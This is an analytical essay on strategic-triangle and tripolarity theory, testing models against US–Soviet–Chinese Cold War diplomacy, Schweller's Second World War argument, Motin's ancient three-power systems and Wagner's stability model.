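Between 1950 and 1989, the United States, the Soviet Union and China went through all four patterns of the strategic triangle, so their history is an obvious test of the model. It is also relevant to the truel, because the two stronger powers each considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, the weakest. Declassified documents show in some detail what American officials were thinking. Soviet thinking is harder to reconstruct because historians have had little access to the relevant archives in Moscow.

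### The alliance and the split

The Soviet Union and China became allies in 1950, leaving the United States as the outcast. The two partners later fell out with each other while the United States stayed hostile to both. Structural balance theory implies that the marriage should have lasted, and Pao's scores imply that Washington should have made peace with one of the partners. The split lowered each partner's score from 1 point to −1, and under Pao's rules neither had any reason to make that move.

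The atomic bomb was part of the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how Mao Zedong began a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955 and Moscow promised him a sample bomb. The aid agreement began to break down in June 1959, before the Soviets had delivered the bomb. Coalition theory suggests one possible reason, that strengthening an ally may create a rival, but ideology and competition for leadership of the communist movement are at least as plausible.

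The three relationships affected one another, as Dittmer's definition of a triangle requires. Beijing protested bitterly when Moscow discussed nuclear arms control with Washington. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping broke off talks in Moscow, possibly because American negotiators were in the city to finish a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

### American plans against China's bomb, 1963–64

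In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". That April, the American military chiefs listed ways of making China accept a test ban, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by forces from Taiwan, air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought open force was unrealistic because China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under pressure. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender.

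In a truel, a binding pact between the two stronger players is disastrous for the weakest, and Washington now tried to arrange one against China. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the plan, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that America's allies were too deeply involved. A pact with Moscow would therefore have strained Washington's relations with allies outside the triangle.

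In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". According to Burr and Richelson, he may have cared more about repairing relations with Beijing, and a leak would have damaged him in the communist world. His refusal also makes sense by Pao's scores. If the Soviet Union had made up with China while improving relations with the United States, it would have been the pivot, scoring 3 points instead of the 1 a partner gets.

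The Americans then considered acting without Moscow. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. The two governments agreed to set up a planning group. By December the military chiefs also had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

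Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against a strike. In a 1963 study he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China and Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. China would want the bomb mostly to deter an attack. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known facilities would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of the three-player duel, his estimate implies that a strike would have weakened China without disabling it.

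The Americans might also have chosen the wrong target. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and mistakenly believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which a successful raid on Baotou alone would have left standing. Johnson's study described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had produced its first satisfactory enriched uranium that January.

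On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone, and the president agreed. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action. Ten days later, Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Burr and Richelson say the Soviet response effectively settled the argument over direct action. It ended the idea of a joint attack, but Johnson had already ruled out an unprovoked American one. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. The planner's studies may also have influenced him, since short summaries had gone to the White House.

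In a 1963 paper, State Department specialists on the Soviet Union argued that a small Chinese nuclear force could help deter the Soviet Union without threatening the United States. Similarly, the strongest player in a truel benefits if the weakest keeps the second-strongest busy. There is little sign that the argument influenced the decision.

The case for a strike was reasonable. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the risk of other countries copying China. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, although delaying China's programme by four or five years might not have prevented that.

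### Soviet soundings about a strike, 1969

The fighting of 1969 began on 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. A larger Soviet counterattack on 15 March failed to dislodge them. Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, puts the deaths from the two clashes at 30 Chinese and at least 91 Soviet soldiers. The weakest of the three players had therefore fired first, at the neighbour best placed to hit back. Lüthi thinks China wanted only to defend its claim to the island and teach the Soviets a lesson, but Moscow responded by hinting at nuclear war.

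On 18 August 1969, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Americans had raised the idea of such an attack with the Soviets six years earlier. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the official's record of the conversation and the arguments it caused in Washington.

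The State Department called Davydov's question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". William Hyland, a member of his staff, argued that a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might remove the problem of China's bomb. Academic advisers disagreed, warning that an attack could destabilise Asia and Europe and that China might suspect Washington of being behind it.

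Hyland was describing the gains of Simmel's rejoicing third, and the Chinese leaders feared that Washington thought the same way. Lüthi reports that Mao and his prime minister, Zhou Enlai, wrongly concluded that the Americans were waiting for China and the Soviet Union to fight so that the United States could join the winning side late. Nixon had told his National Security Council on 14 August that he would not "gang up" on China with the Soviets, but he had not said so publicly.

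American officials made the Soviet soundings public on 27 August. According to CNA, an American defence-research organisation, this disclosure made the threats much more credible to Beijing, which had dismissed earlier ones. China began preparing for war within a day. Zhou met the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened on 20 October. By then, most of China's leaders had left the capital because they expected an attack.

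We don't know whether Moscow ever seriously intended to strike. Lüthi says the Soviet leaders were undecided, and eventually dismissed nuclear war against such a populous country as unfeasible. American experts on the Soviet Union had similarly noted in June that a strike could not remove the Chinese threat permanently. Zhou had warned through a Pakistani official that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries". China had only a small nuclear force, but it could have drawn the Soviet Union into a long war along an enormous border.

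The soundings may also have been a bluff to bring China to the negotiating table. If so, it partly worked. China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the old border treaties were unequal, and CIA analysts thought Beijing had "flinched". But the talks did not settle the border, and the threats gave China another reason to approach Washington.

The timing makes it doubtful that the United States prevented the attack. Kissinger did not ask Nixon to approve a statement deploring a possible strike until 29 September, after Zhou and Kosygin had met, and Burr could not establish whether the instructions went out. The leak of 27 August may have made a surprise attack harder, but it didn't reveal how the United States would respond to one.

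### Kissinger's triangular diplomacy

Under both theories, two of the three hostile powers should make peace, as the United States and China did. Kissinger visited Beijing secretly in July 1971 and Nixon followed in February 1972. In May Nixon went to Moscow, where he signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. By Pao's scores, peace with China raised the United States from −1 to 1, and better relations with the Soviet Union raised it to 3. China rose to 1 and then fell back to −1, so it had reason to dislike the second step.

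In the usual account, the border war pushed China towards the United States and Washington took advantage. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* connects the border crisis with China's change of policy, but notes earlier signs of the change. In late 1968 China quickly accepted an American proposal to restart ambassadors' talks, and in January 1969 Mao had the newspapers print Nixon's inaugural address.

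Lüthi goes further, arguing that none of the three governments had a worked-out strategy in 1969. Mao had asked four marshals who had lost their political posts to study China's position. Their report of 11 July was the first official Chinese analysis to describe a triangle of powers, and it advised continued opposition to both the United States and the Soviet Union. They did not recommend playing "the American card" until September. China's leaders seem to have adopted the theory after the crisis had begun.

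The players also did not see each other's moves clearly, although the models usually assume they do. On 10 October Kissinger used a Pakistani channel to tell China that two American destroyers would leave the Taiwan Strait. He presented this as a concession, although Washington had already decided on it to save money. The message took about five weeks to reach Zhou.

Kissinger claimed that the opening to China made Moscow more willing to deal. The dates partly support him, because the Soviet Union agreed to a summit within three months of the July 1971 announcement that Nixon would visit China. But arms talks had begun in November 1969, and Washington and Moscow had announced an important compromise in May 1971, before Kissinger's trip. Moscow also had its own reasons for an agreement, including the cost of the arms race. The opening probably helped with the timing of the summit, but it is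 much harder to show that it produced better terms. It also did not bring the quick end to the Vietnam War that Nixon had hoped Moscow and Beijing would help him get.

### From normalisation to reconciliation, 1979–89

The United States and China established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. Détente with Moscow collapsed after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, leaving the Soviet Union as the outcast. Balance theory allows this change, but Pao's scores predicted that Moscow and Beijing would make peace, which took another ten years.

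China began to move away from Washington almost as soon as the marriage formed. In 1982 it announced an independent foreign policy and named three obstacles to normal relations with Moscow: Soviet forces on its borders, the occupation of Afghanistan, and Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. *The Present Stage in Sino-Soviet Relations* (Gelman, 1984) found that contacts had been improving gradually for more than two years, with more cultural and sporting exchanges and the first few Chinese students in two decades.

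The Heritage Foundation's *Is Beijing Playing Its Moscow Card?* says that China had come to see its relations with Moscow as equally important to those with Washington, while taking a harder line on Taiwan. Under Pao's scores, a partner should behave this way. China was also in a better position to take the risk than in 1969, when it feared a Soviet attack.

The last steps depended on both of the other relationships. NBR's *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy* describes how the Soviet Union withdrew divisions from Mongolia and reduced its forces in eastern Siberia, while China cut its own army. Most of these cuts were unilateral, and each government apparently expected the other to respond eventually. The Soviet Union also scrapped its SS-20 missiles, one of the threats to China, under a 1987 treaty with the United States.

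The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited Beijing in May 1989 to complete the reconciliation. For a few weeks, all three countries were on fairly good terms. On 4 June the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the United States imposed sanctions. This ménage was short-lived, as Dittmer would expect, but it ended because of a domestic crisis in China rather than rivalry among the three countries.

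The table compares the two theories with what happened. The classifications are rough, and historians could reasonably date some of the changes differently.

| Starting pattern | Structural balance predicts | Pao's scores predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s: Soviet–Chinese marriage | No change | US makes peace with one partner | The partners split |
| 1960s: all three hostile | Two make peace | Two make peace, then one of them makes peace with the third | US improved relations with China, then with the Soviet Union |
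| 1972: US as pivot | Marriage or ménage | Ménage | US–Chinese marriage by the end of 1979 |
| 1980: US–Chinese marriage | No change | Soviet Union makes peace with one partner | China gradually moved towards the pivot position |
| Mid-1980s: China near the pivot position | Marriage or ménage | Ménage | Ménage by May 1989 |
| May 1989: ménage | No change | No change | US–Chinese relations broke down within weeks |

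Pao's scores correctly predict three of the six changes. Balance theory correctly predicts two, or three if we count the first step away from general hostility. Its predictions are also easier to meet, because it allows two outcomes whenever there is a pivot. Neither theory predicts how long a change should take, and some took a decade.

Specialists haven't done much better. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* describes fifty years of failing to predict this triangle's course. *The Sino-Russia-US Strategic Triangle*, also from the Asan Forum, says that Washington failed to notice Moscow and Beijing drawing closer in the 1980s, and suggests that dominant powers tend to take their partners for granted.

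### What the event data show

A few turning points are a small sample, and anyone who picks them can be accused of choosing those that suit a theory. Event data can avoid both problems. Researchers use news reports to record who did what to whom, score each act from very hostile to very cooperative, and add up the scores for each period. For three states this gives six series, one for each state's acts towards each of the other two.

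In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Goldstein and Freeman applied this approach to the three powers from 1948 to 1989. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the recent past of all six. Suppose Washington makes a friendly gesture to Moscow in March. If Moscow is then friendlier to Washington in April than expected from its own past behaviour, that is evidence of reciprocity. If Beijing changes its behaviour towards Moscow, the response is triangular. If a state carries on as before, the researchers call its behaviour routine.

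The book concluded that the three powers reciprocated each other's behaviour and that reciprocity worked as a way to get cooperation. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found that each state's behaviour was a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity, and that the three relationships were connected in complex, asymmetrical ways. The connections support the basic idea of a strategic triangle, but the asymmetry fits less well with simple scoring rules like Pao's, which assume that every player responds to the same change in the same way. If routine explains part of what governments do, it may also help explain why the predicted changes were so slow.

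The method relies on news reports, which could not record Nixon's secret messages through Pakistan and Romania when he sent them. Those messages were some of the most important moves in the triangle. Even if one government's actions predict another's, the second may not be responding to the first, because both may be reacting to the same outside event at different speeds.

Triangular responses may not be common elsewhere. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* used similar methods on 12 relationships and found reciprocity in most of them. It found significant responses to American actions in only a few, although these included important cases such as Israel and the Palestinians. An analyst should therefore check that the relationships are linked before using a triangle model.

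### Whether China and the triangle mattered

Motin doesn't count China as a pole during the Cold War because it lacked a secure nuclear force, one that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The documents support this. In 1965 the US Navy worried that China might soon fire missiles from a submarine and make the attack look Soviet, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Two governments also considered destroying China's nuclear programme, which they would hardly have done if they had been certain of nuclear retaliation.

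But China still affected what the superpowers did. According to Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the Chinese border in three years. Those troops were not available for use in Europe. China's size also made it difficult to defeat, even though its nuclear sites were easy to hit. China was strong enough for a strategic triangle but probably not for a tripolar system. We can therefore use these events to test Dittmer's model, but they provide little evidence about theories of war among three poles.

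The triangle is least useful for explaining why the alliance broke up. Both theories predicted that at least one partner would stay loyal to the other, but Moscow and Beijing had serious disputes over ideology, nuclear aid and territory. *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* says many analysts overstated the effect of the border dispute for decades. The two countries reconciled in 1989 but did not sign their first major border agreement until 1991. If the border had been the main cause of the split, we would expect them to have settled it before reconciling.

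## Schweller's case that three-power systems are especially unstable

Randall Schweller looked for evidence about three-power systems in the Second World War instead of the Cold War, first in a 1993 article, *Tripolarity and the Second World War*, and then in *Deadly Imbalances*. He argued that the world then had three poles and that this helped make it so dangerous.

Other scholars already considered three-power systems unstable. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two of three great powers would soon gang up on the third and share the spoils, leaving a bipolar system, with only two great powers. In 1981 Robert Gilpin wrote that scholars disagreed about whether two poles or many were more stable, but that almost all of them considered three the least stable number. Wagner reached the opposite conclusion in 1986.

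### Why any friendship is a threat

Schweller's argument starts from his test for a pole. To qualify, a state must have more than half the military capability of the strongest state, as Matos (2022) quotes it in *Realpolitik e teoria da tripolaridade*. Any two poles together can therefore defeat the third.

In a larger system, the victim of such an alliance could look for its own allies. Suppose five powers have ten units of strength each and two of them combine against a third. The victim can match them by recruiting a fourth. With only three powers, the victim has nobody left to recruit.

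The victim would also struggle to save itself by arming. If one of two equal powers falls a tenth behind the other, it can catch up by growing about 11%. But if two of three equal powers combine, the third has to double its strength to match them before they attack.

Any friendship between two poles is therefore dangerous for the third, even if neither friend intends harm. Motin points out that when two poles stop worrying about each other, they can free forces to use against the third. Each pole has a reason to make a deal with one of the others before those two make a deal with each other. Motin also thinks that leaders are more cautious in systems with many powers, because they cannot be sure who might join the other side.

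### The four distributions of power

Schweller distinguishes four distributions of strength among three poles, the only ones possible if any two poles can outweigh the third. They match Caplow's types 1, 2, 3 and 5. For each distribution, the table gives the alliance to expect if all three poles want to expand and care only about power. The last column shows how much the excluded pole would have to grow to equal that alliance's strength.

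| Distribution | Example | Expected alliance | Growth needed by the excluded pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2–2–2 | Any two | 100% |
| One stronger, two equal | 3–2–2 | The two weaker poles | 33% |
| Two equal, one weaker | 3–3–2 | The weakest with either of the others | 67% |
| All different | 4–3–2 | The two weaker poles | 25% |

The claim that an isolated power cannot save itself is therefore strongest when the three powers are equal. At 4–3–2, the expected victim is the leader, which needs to grow by only a quarter to match the other two combined. A large state might achieve that in a few years of rearmament. The weakest power would have to grow by 250% if the other two combined against it.

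When power is split 3–3–2, both stronger poles need the weakest pole's support. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) distinguishes two ways the weakest can use this position. A balancer keeps its two rivals deadlocked, while a kingmaker supports whichever rival offers it more. Being a balancer seems safer, because a kingmaker that helps one rival destroy the other is left alone with a stronger neighbour.

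### Which powers want change

Schweller's predictions depend on the powers' aims as well as their strength. Matos reproduces Schweller's graph of stability against the number of poles and explains that it treats all three poles of a tripolar system as revisionist, meaning they want to overturn the existing order. The prediction changes if some of them are status-quo powers, which want to keep that order.

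Schweller expresses this difference by calculating a state's interest in change as *x* − *y*, where *x* is the losses it would accept to gain more of what it values and *y* is the losses it would accept to defend what it already has. The result is positive for a revisionist state and negative for a status-quo state. A state that would accept losses of 10 to expand and 40 to defend itself scores −30.

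He gives animal names to four types of state along this scale. Lions are satisfied great powers that will sacrifice a lot to protect what they have. Lambs will sacrifice little either to defend themselves or to expand. Jackals want limited gains and follow a stronger aggressor to get them. Wolves have unlimited aims and will take great risks.

Since any two poles can defeat the third, the number of revisionists matters more than the exact distribution of strength:

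- With no revisionists, nobody wants to start a war, although each pole may doubt that the others are really satisfied.
- With one revisionist, the other two can always stop it by acting together. The main danger is that each leaves the fighting to the other, as lions are tempted to do.
- With two revisionists, the pair can always defeat the status-quo power and divide what it has. The victim's best hope is to buy one of them off or set them against each other.
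- With three revisionists, any pair might form, and each pole has reason to hurry.

The distribution of strength still affects the margin for error. Suppose the strengths are 4–3–2 and the leader is the only revisionist. The other two have five points against its four, but if the weakest commits only half its strength, the sides are equal.

Including states' aims makes the theory more realistic, but it weakens the claim that three-power systems are especially unstable. If two satisfied poles can contain one revisionist, a system with three poles isn't dangerous in itself. A reader commenting on Peter T.'s *Reconsiderations* (2016), an essay about *Deadly Imbalances*, objects that the book's argument is supposed to be about the number of powers but often depends on which of them want change.

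Motin avoids this problem by assuming that states cannot know each other's intentions, so all of them seek more power when they can. That makes the number of poles central again. The drawback is that his version must make the same prediction for one wolf facing two lions as for two wolves facing one lion.

### Dividing the spoils at 9–6–3

Motin draws on *Deadly Imbalances* for an example of three powers, here called A, B and C, with strengths of 9, 6 and 3. The table covers every possible alliance among them, assuming the winners divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own. It gives exact figures where Motin rounds to whole points.

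| Alliance | A | B | C | Weaker survivor as a share of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 67% |
| A and C defeat B | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 33% |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

B does much better allying with C than with A, ending with 12 points instead of 7.2 and becoming the strongest power. C also does better allying with B, ending with 6 points instead of 4.5 and with half the other survivor's strength instead of a third. The two weaker powers should therefore combine against A.

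When the winners divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own, the ratio between them stays the same, so the last column would not change if the loser's strength disappeared instead. An attack on an AI rival is more likely to destroy its capability than to transfer it, but B and C would still have reason to prefer each other as partners.

However, the example doesn't quite fit Schweller's theory. C has only a third of A's strength, so it fails his test for a pole. B and C together also only match A's strength, as in the 3–2–1 case in Caplow's theory, so they might win no spoils to divide.

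C might also refuse to help destroy A even if victory were certain, because it would then face a stronger B alone, as in the 4–3–2 case. Motin therefore thinks the weakest power has the strongest interest in the survival of all three. Its best policy may be to help B resist A without helping B destroy A.

A revisionist C might even join A. Siding with the stronger power is called bandwagoning, and Schweller argues that states usually do it for profit rather than out of fear. Hungary, for example, wanted territory from Czechoslovakia. When Germany broke up the country in March 1939, Hitler gave Hungary the rest of Ruthenia, Czechoslovakia's eastern tip. Hungary left the League of Nations the following month.

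C gains 1.5 points by joining A but then faces a power three times its size. Motin calls this self-defeating in the long term. That seems right if C's choice decides who wins, but if A is going to defeat B anyway, C gets nothing by staying out.

### Testing the argument on the Second World War

Schweller's three poles were Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Matos dates the three-pole system from 1935, when Germany became strong enough to qualify, while Motin says Schweller's starts after 1936. Schweller measured strength with figures that combine industrial production, population and military strength, taken from the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on states and conflicts. On this measure, Britain, France, Italy and Japan were "lesser great powers", a rank below the poles.

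The war broadly fits the argument. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union, previously bitter enemies, signed a non-aggression pact. The Soviets supplied raw materials such as iron and oil, and the Germans supplied military equipment. With its eastern border quiet, Germany could concentrate on the west. Matos writes that Hitler wanted few allies because each would then get a larger share of the spoils. Gamson's players similarly avoid partners who bring more than they need.

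In 1941 Hitler attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Schweller argues that he thereby forced them into the only coalition that could stop him from winning in Europe. Germany had conquered regions with more than 40% of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet capacity in coal, pig iron and aluminium, but it still could not match the other two poles. The war left the United States and the Soviet Union as the only poles, as Waltz's argument implies.

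In 1939, though, the two poles that combined, Germany and the Soviet Union, were not attacking the third, the United States, which was an ocean away. The first victims were Poland, France and other states that Schweller ranks below the poles. His argument fits the years after 1941 much better than the outbreak of the war.

#### Whether Britain and France counted

Motin rejects the claim that there were three poles. He says Schweller's own figures for military power in 1940 look more like those of a multipolar system, one with more than three poles, in which France, Germany and the Soviet Union were the leading powers. Even on the eve of the war, the German military had no obvious advantage over the French.

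Peter T. makes a similar objection about Britain. The index puts Britain well behind Germany in the 1930s, but Britain controlled the seas, was a major financial centre and could draw on India and the dominions, the self-governing countries of its empire. An index that gives each country a single number for a given year cannot show that Germany was stronger at first but Britain had greater reserves for a long war.

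This affects the argument's central step, that an isolated power has nobody else to turn to. In 1939 Stalin could choose between Germany on one side and Britain and France on the other. A model with only three poles leaves out that choice, which was probably the most important diplomatic decision of the year.

Schweller could reply that the poles did decide the war, since France fell within weeks in 1940 and Britain could not have defeated Germany alone. This is a strong argument about the outcome, but it is less helpful for explaining what governments did beforehand, because few of them expected France to collapse so quickly.

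#### Whether leaders knew their own strength

Peter T. also objects that the theory assumes states have a fairly accurate view of power, although *Deadly Imbalances* describes serious errors by all of these states. Hitler, for instance, believed a shortage of shipping would keep the United States from intervening effectively in Europe. As Schweller adds factors to account for such decisions, his theory becomes more of a description than an explanation.

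*Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998) places Schweller among scholars who think that material power shapes foreign policy indirectly, through leaders' perceptions and the way their governments work. On this view, a leader's mistake doesn't refute the theory. But to predict a leader's actions, an analyst would need to know beforehand what the leader believes about their state's strength. Historians can often learn this from archives, but forecasters usually can't.

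### Motin's three ancient systems

Motin looks for clearer examples in the ancient world. He counts "central wars", intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could destroy or demote at least one of them.

The first system formed after the break-up of Alexander the Great's empire. From 281 to 202 BC its three great powers were Egypt, the Seleucid Empire in Asia, and Macedon. Egypt and the Seleucids fought four central wars, mostly over southern Syria, Lebanon and Judaea. Macedon joined the Seleucids against Egypt in the second. Motin leaves out a war between Egypt and Macedon from 267 to 261 BC because neither kingdom was in serious danger.

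The second system was China's Three Kingdoms, which Schweller dates from AD 214 to 264. Wei was much stronger than either Shu or Wu. In 217 Wu bandwagoned with Wei to gain territory. Declaring allegiance to Wei freed Wu to attack Shu two years later and take Shu's eastern lands. Once Shu was no longer a threat, Wu renounced its allegiance and later fought alongside Shu to restrain Wei. Wei conquered Shu in 263–264 and was then strong enough to overwhelm Wu.

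The third system, also in China, lasted from 535 to 577. Eastern Wei was the strongest power at first, followed by Liang in the south and Western Wei. A rebellion in Eastern Wei in 547 drew in both neighbours, and when Liang then fell into civil war, the other two seized parts of it. Western Wei, renamed Northern Zhou, conquered its eastern rival in a second war.

The table uses troop estimates from different years, so the shares are approximate.

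| Period | Powers, strongest first | Troops | Weakest as a share of strongest | Central wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 281–202 BC | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 70,000–75,000; 60,000–70,000; 40,000 | 55% | 4 |
| AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 500,000; 230,000; 102,000 | 20% | 3 |
| AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei | 200,000; 100,000; 50,000 | 25% | 2 |

The two weaker powers usually opposed the strongest, as the 9–6–3 example suggests. Macedon and the Seleucids kept a long peace with each other, and Shu and Wu were allies for most of the period. Liang and Western Wei never formed an open alliance, but both fought Eastern Wei more than they fought each other.

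The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest started none. Motin suggests that the second-strongest power starts wars because it has the most to gain from destroying the strongest and doesn't expect the weakest to rescue the strongest. The weakest avoids starting wars because it doesn't want to be left alone with a stronger survivor.

A pole's sudden decline could be as dangerous as its strength. Motin finds four occasions when one pole seemed about to collapse and the other two rushed to take its territory. For example, Egypt faced a major rebellion from 207 BC, and its king died in 204. The Seleucids and Macedon secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions, then attacked in 202. So a three-power system may become more violent when one power is in trouble at home, even if no new alliance has threatened it.

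### How much three cases can show

Motin counts nine central wars in 174 years of tripolar systems, or about one every 19 years. His earlier research found one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 years in multipolar systems. With a larger dataset, those figures become 31 and 85 years. By either set of figures, central wars were considerably more frequent in tripolar systems.

But nine wars are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If wars began at random at a constant average rate, nine in 174 years would be compatible with any average from one every 10 years to one every 42. That range includes the earlier figures for both bipolar and multipolar systems, but not the 85-year figure. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because one war often led to the next.

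The count also depends on where one war ends and another begins. Motin accepts that the whole Three Kingdoms period could count as a single conflict, which would leave seven wars, or one every 25 years. Adding the war between Egypt and Macedon to his original nine would give ten, or one every 17 years.

The systems he compares also come from different times and places. His earlier figure of 39 years for multipolar systems comes from wars between 1556 and 1945, while his three-power systems ended before AD 600. Ancient kingdoms may have fought more often for reasons unrelated to the number of great powers. A better test would compare the same region before and after it had three poles, with similar weapons and forms of government.

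Motin chose cases that differed in most respects, reasoning that anything they had in common was probably due to having three poles. This gives some support to the patterns he found in alliances and in the treatment of declining powers. It is weaker evidence that three poles cause more war than two or four, because all of his cases had three poles. Two of the three cases also come from long struggles to reunify China, which could explain much of the fighting.

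The Chinese cases fit Schweller's argument less well than they first appear to. Shu and Wu together had about 332,000 soldiers against Wei's 500,000, and Liang and Western Wei together had about 150,000 against Eastern Wei's 200,000. On these figures, the rule that any two powers can defeat the third didn't hold. Only the Mediterranean system passes Schweller's test by army size, but it fails badly by revenue, since Macedon collected about 200 talents of silver a year and Egypt 14,800.

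Troop numbers overstate Wei's advantage, because Wei had to guard long borders and attack across mountains and the Yangzi River. The contest may have been more even in practice. But if geography decides which alliances could win, the half-strength test alone cannot show whether a system is dangerous.

Motin's choice of cases could also have biased the result, though not necessarily in his favour. He left out several three-power systems that lasted only a few years. If those ended in wars, including them would make three-power systems look even more violent. Leaving them out also makes the three he kept, which lasted about 40 to 80 years, a poor guide to how long such systems usually survive.

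## Models in which three powers are stable

In Wagner's 1986 model, all three powers survive. If two of them attack the third, one attacker stops before the third is destroyed, because once the third was gone, the stronger attacker could destroy the weaker. The powers may still lose territory and fight repeatedly, so the result is compatible with Motin's high count of wars in three-power systems. But it contradicts Schweller's expectation that two poles will combine and destroy the third, and the view that a three-power system soon loses a member.

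### How an attack proceeds in Wagner's model

Each state's resources are also its fighting strength. A state directs its forces at particular opponents and needs time to redirect them. An attacker that meets no resistance gradually absorbs its victim's resources. Each state can see what the others have already done, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

Suppose A has 110 units, B has 100 and C has 90, and fighting transfers units between states without destroying any. The total is 300, so a state with more than 150 can defeat the other two together. If A overruns C while B does nothing, A will have 200 units against B's 100. B therefore has to help C before A gains 40 units and reaches 150.

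How long B can wait depends on two speeds. If A absorbs five units a week and B needs three weeks to redirect its forces, A will gain 15 units while B is turning around. B can leave its decision until A reaches 135, five weeks into the attack. If A absorbs 20 units a week, it will reach 150 in two weeks, and B would have had to start moving a week before the attack began. In general, B can rescue C only if

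*rt* ≤ *R*/2 − *a*

where *r* is the rate at which the attacker absorbs resources, *t* is the time B needs to redirect its forces, *R* is the total and *a* is the attacker's strength at the start.

B could instead join the attack. C cannot hold off both attackers, but it can use all its forces against one and leave the other unopposed. If C resists A, B takes C's resources freely and will pass 150 after gaining 50. A, which has gained little, must then rescue C by turning on B. If C resists B instead, B must rescue C by turning on A.

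C still loses some of its resources. Wagner notes that how much it keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker absorbs them compared with how fast the other attacker can redirect its forces. He suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over dividing Germany may be a real example of victors who could not stop each other from exploiting a division.

The model also implies that better enforcement of treaties can be dangerous. If a treaty could guarantee that A took exactly 40 of C's units and B took 50, C would be eliminated, and A and B would each have 150 units, so neither could defeat the other. C survives only because A and B cannot rely on such a treaty.

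### Three compared with other numbers

Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can all be stable, but that three is the most stable number in a well-defined sense. This may be because two states are safe only if they are exactly equal, since even at 155 to 145 the larger can eliminate the smaller. With three, no state can eliminate another as long as none starts with more than half and the others have time to respond.

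A small state can be worse off as one of four states than as one of three. If three states have 145, 140 and 15 units, the smallest can give either of the others a majority, so each of them has a reason to stop the other from taking it. If four states have 100, 95, 90 and 15, any two of the larger ones have a majority without the smallest, and none of them reaches a majority by adding only the smallest, so its survival doesn't affect who can defeat whom.

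Schweller's test would exclude a state with 15 units from being a pole when the strongest has 145, but in this model 15 units are enough to protect it. The drawback is that the protection disappears completely if the leader has 151 units, and nobody can measure national power that precisely.

Wagner also finds that at least one distribution of power in each type of system produces peace as well as survival. The more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal, so a balance of power in his model does not require equally strong powers.

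### Buying safety by giving up resources

A threatened state may be able to reach one of these unequal distributions without a war. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but limit that desire because they need their countries to survive. *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) develops the theory and calls a system "system stable" if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It calls a system "resource stable" if only differences in economic growth can change the distribution of power, a condition that Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, describes as frozen.

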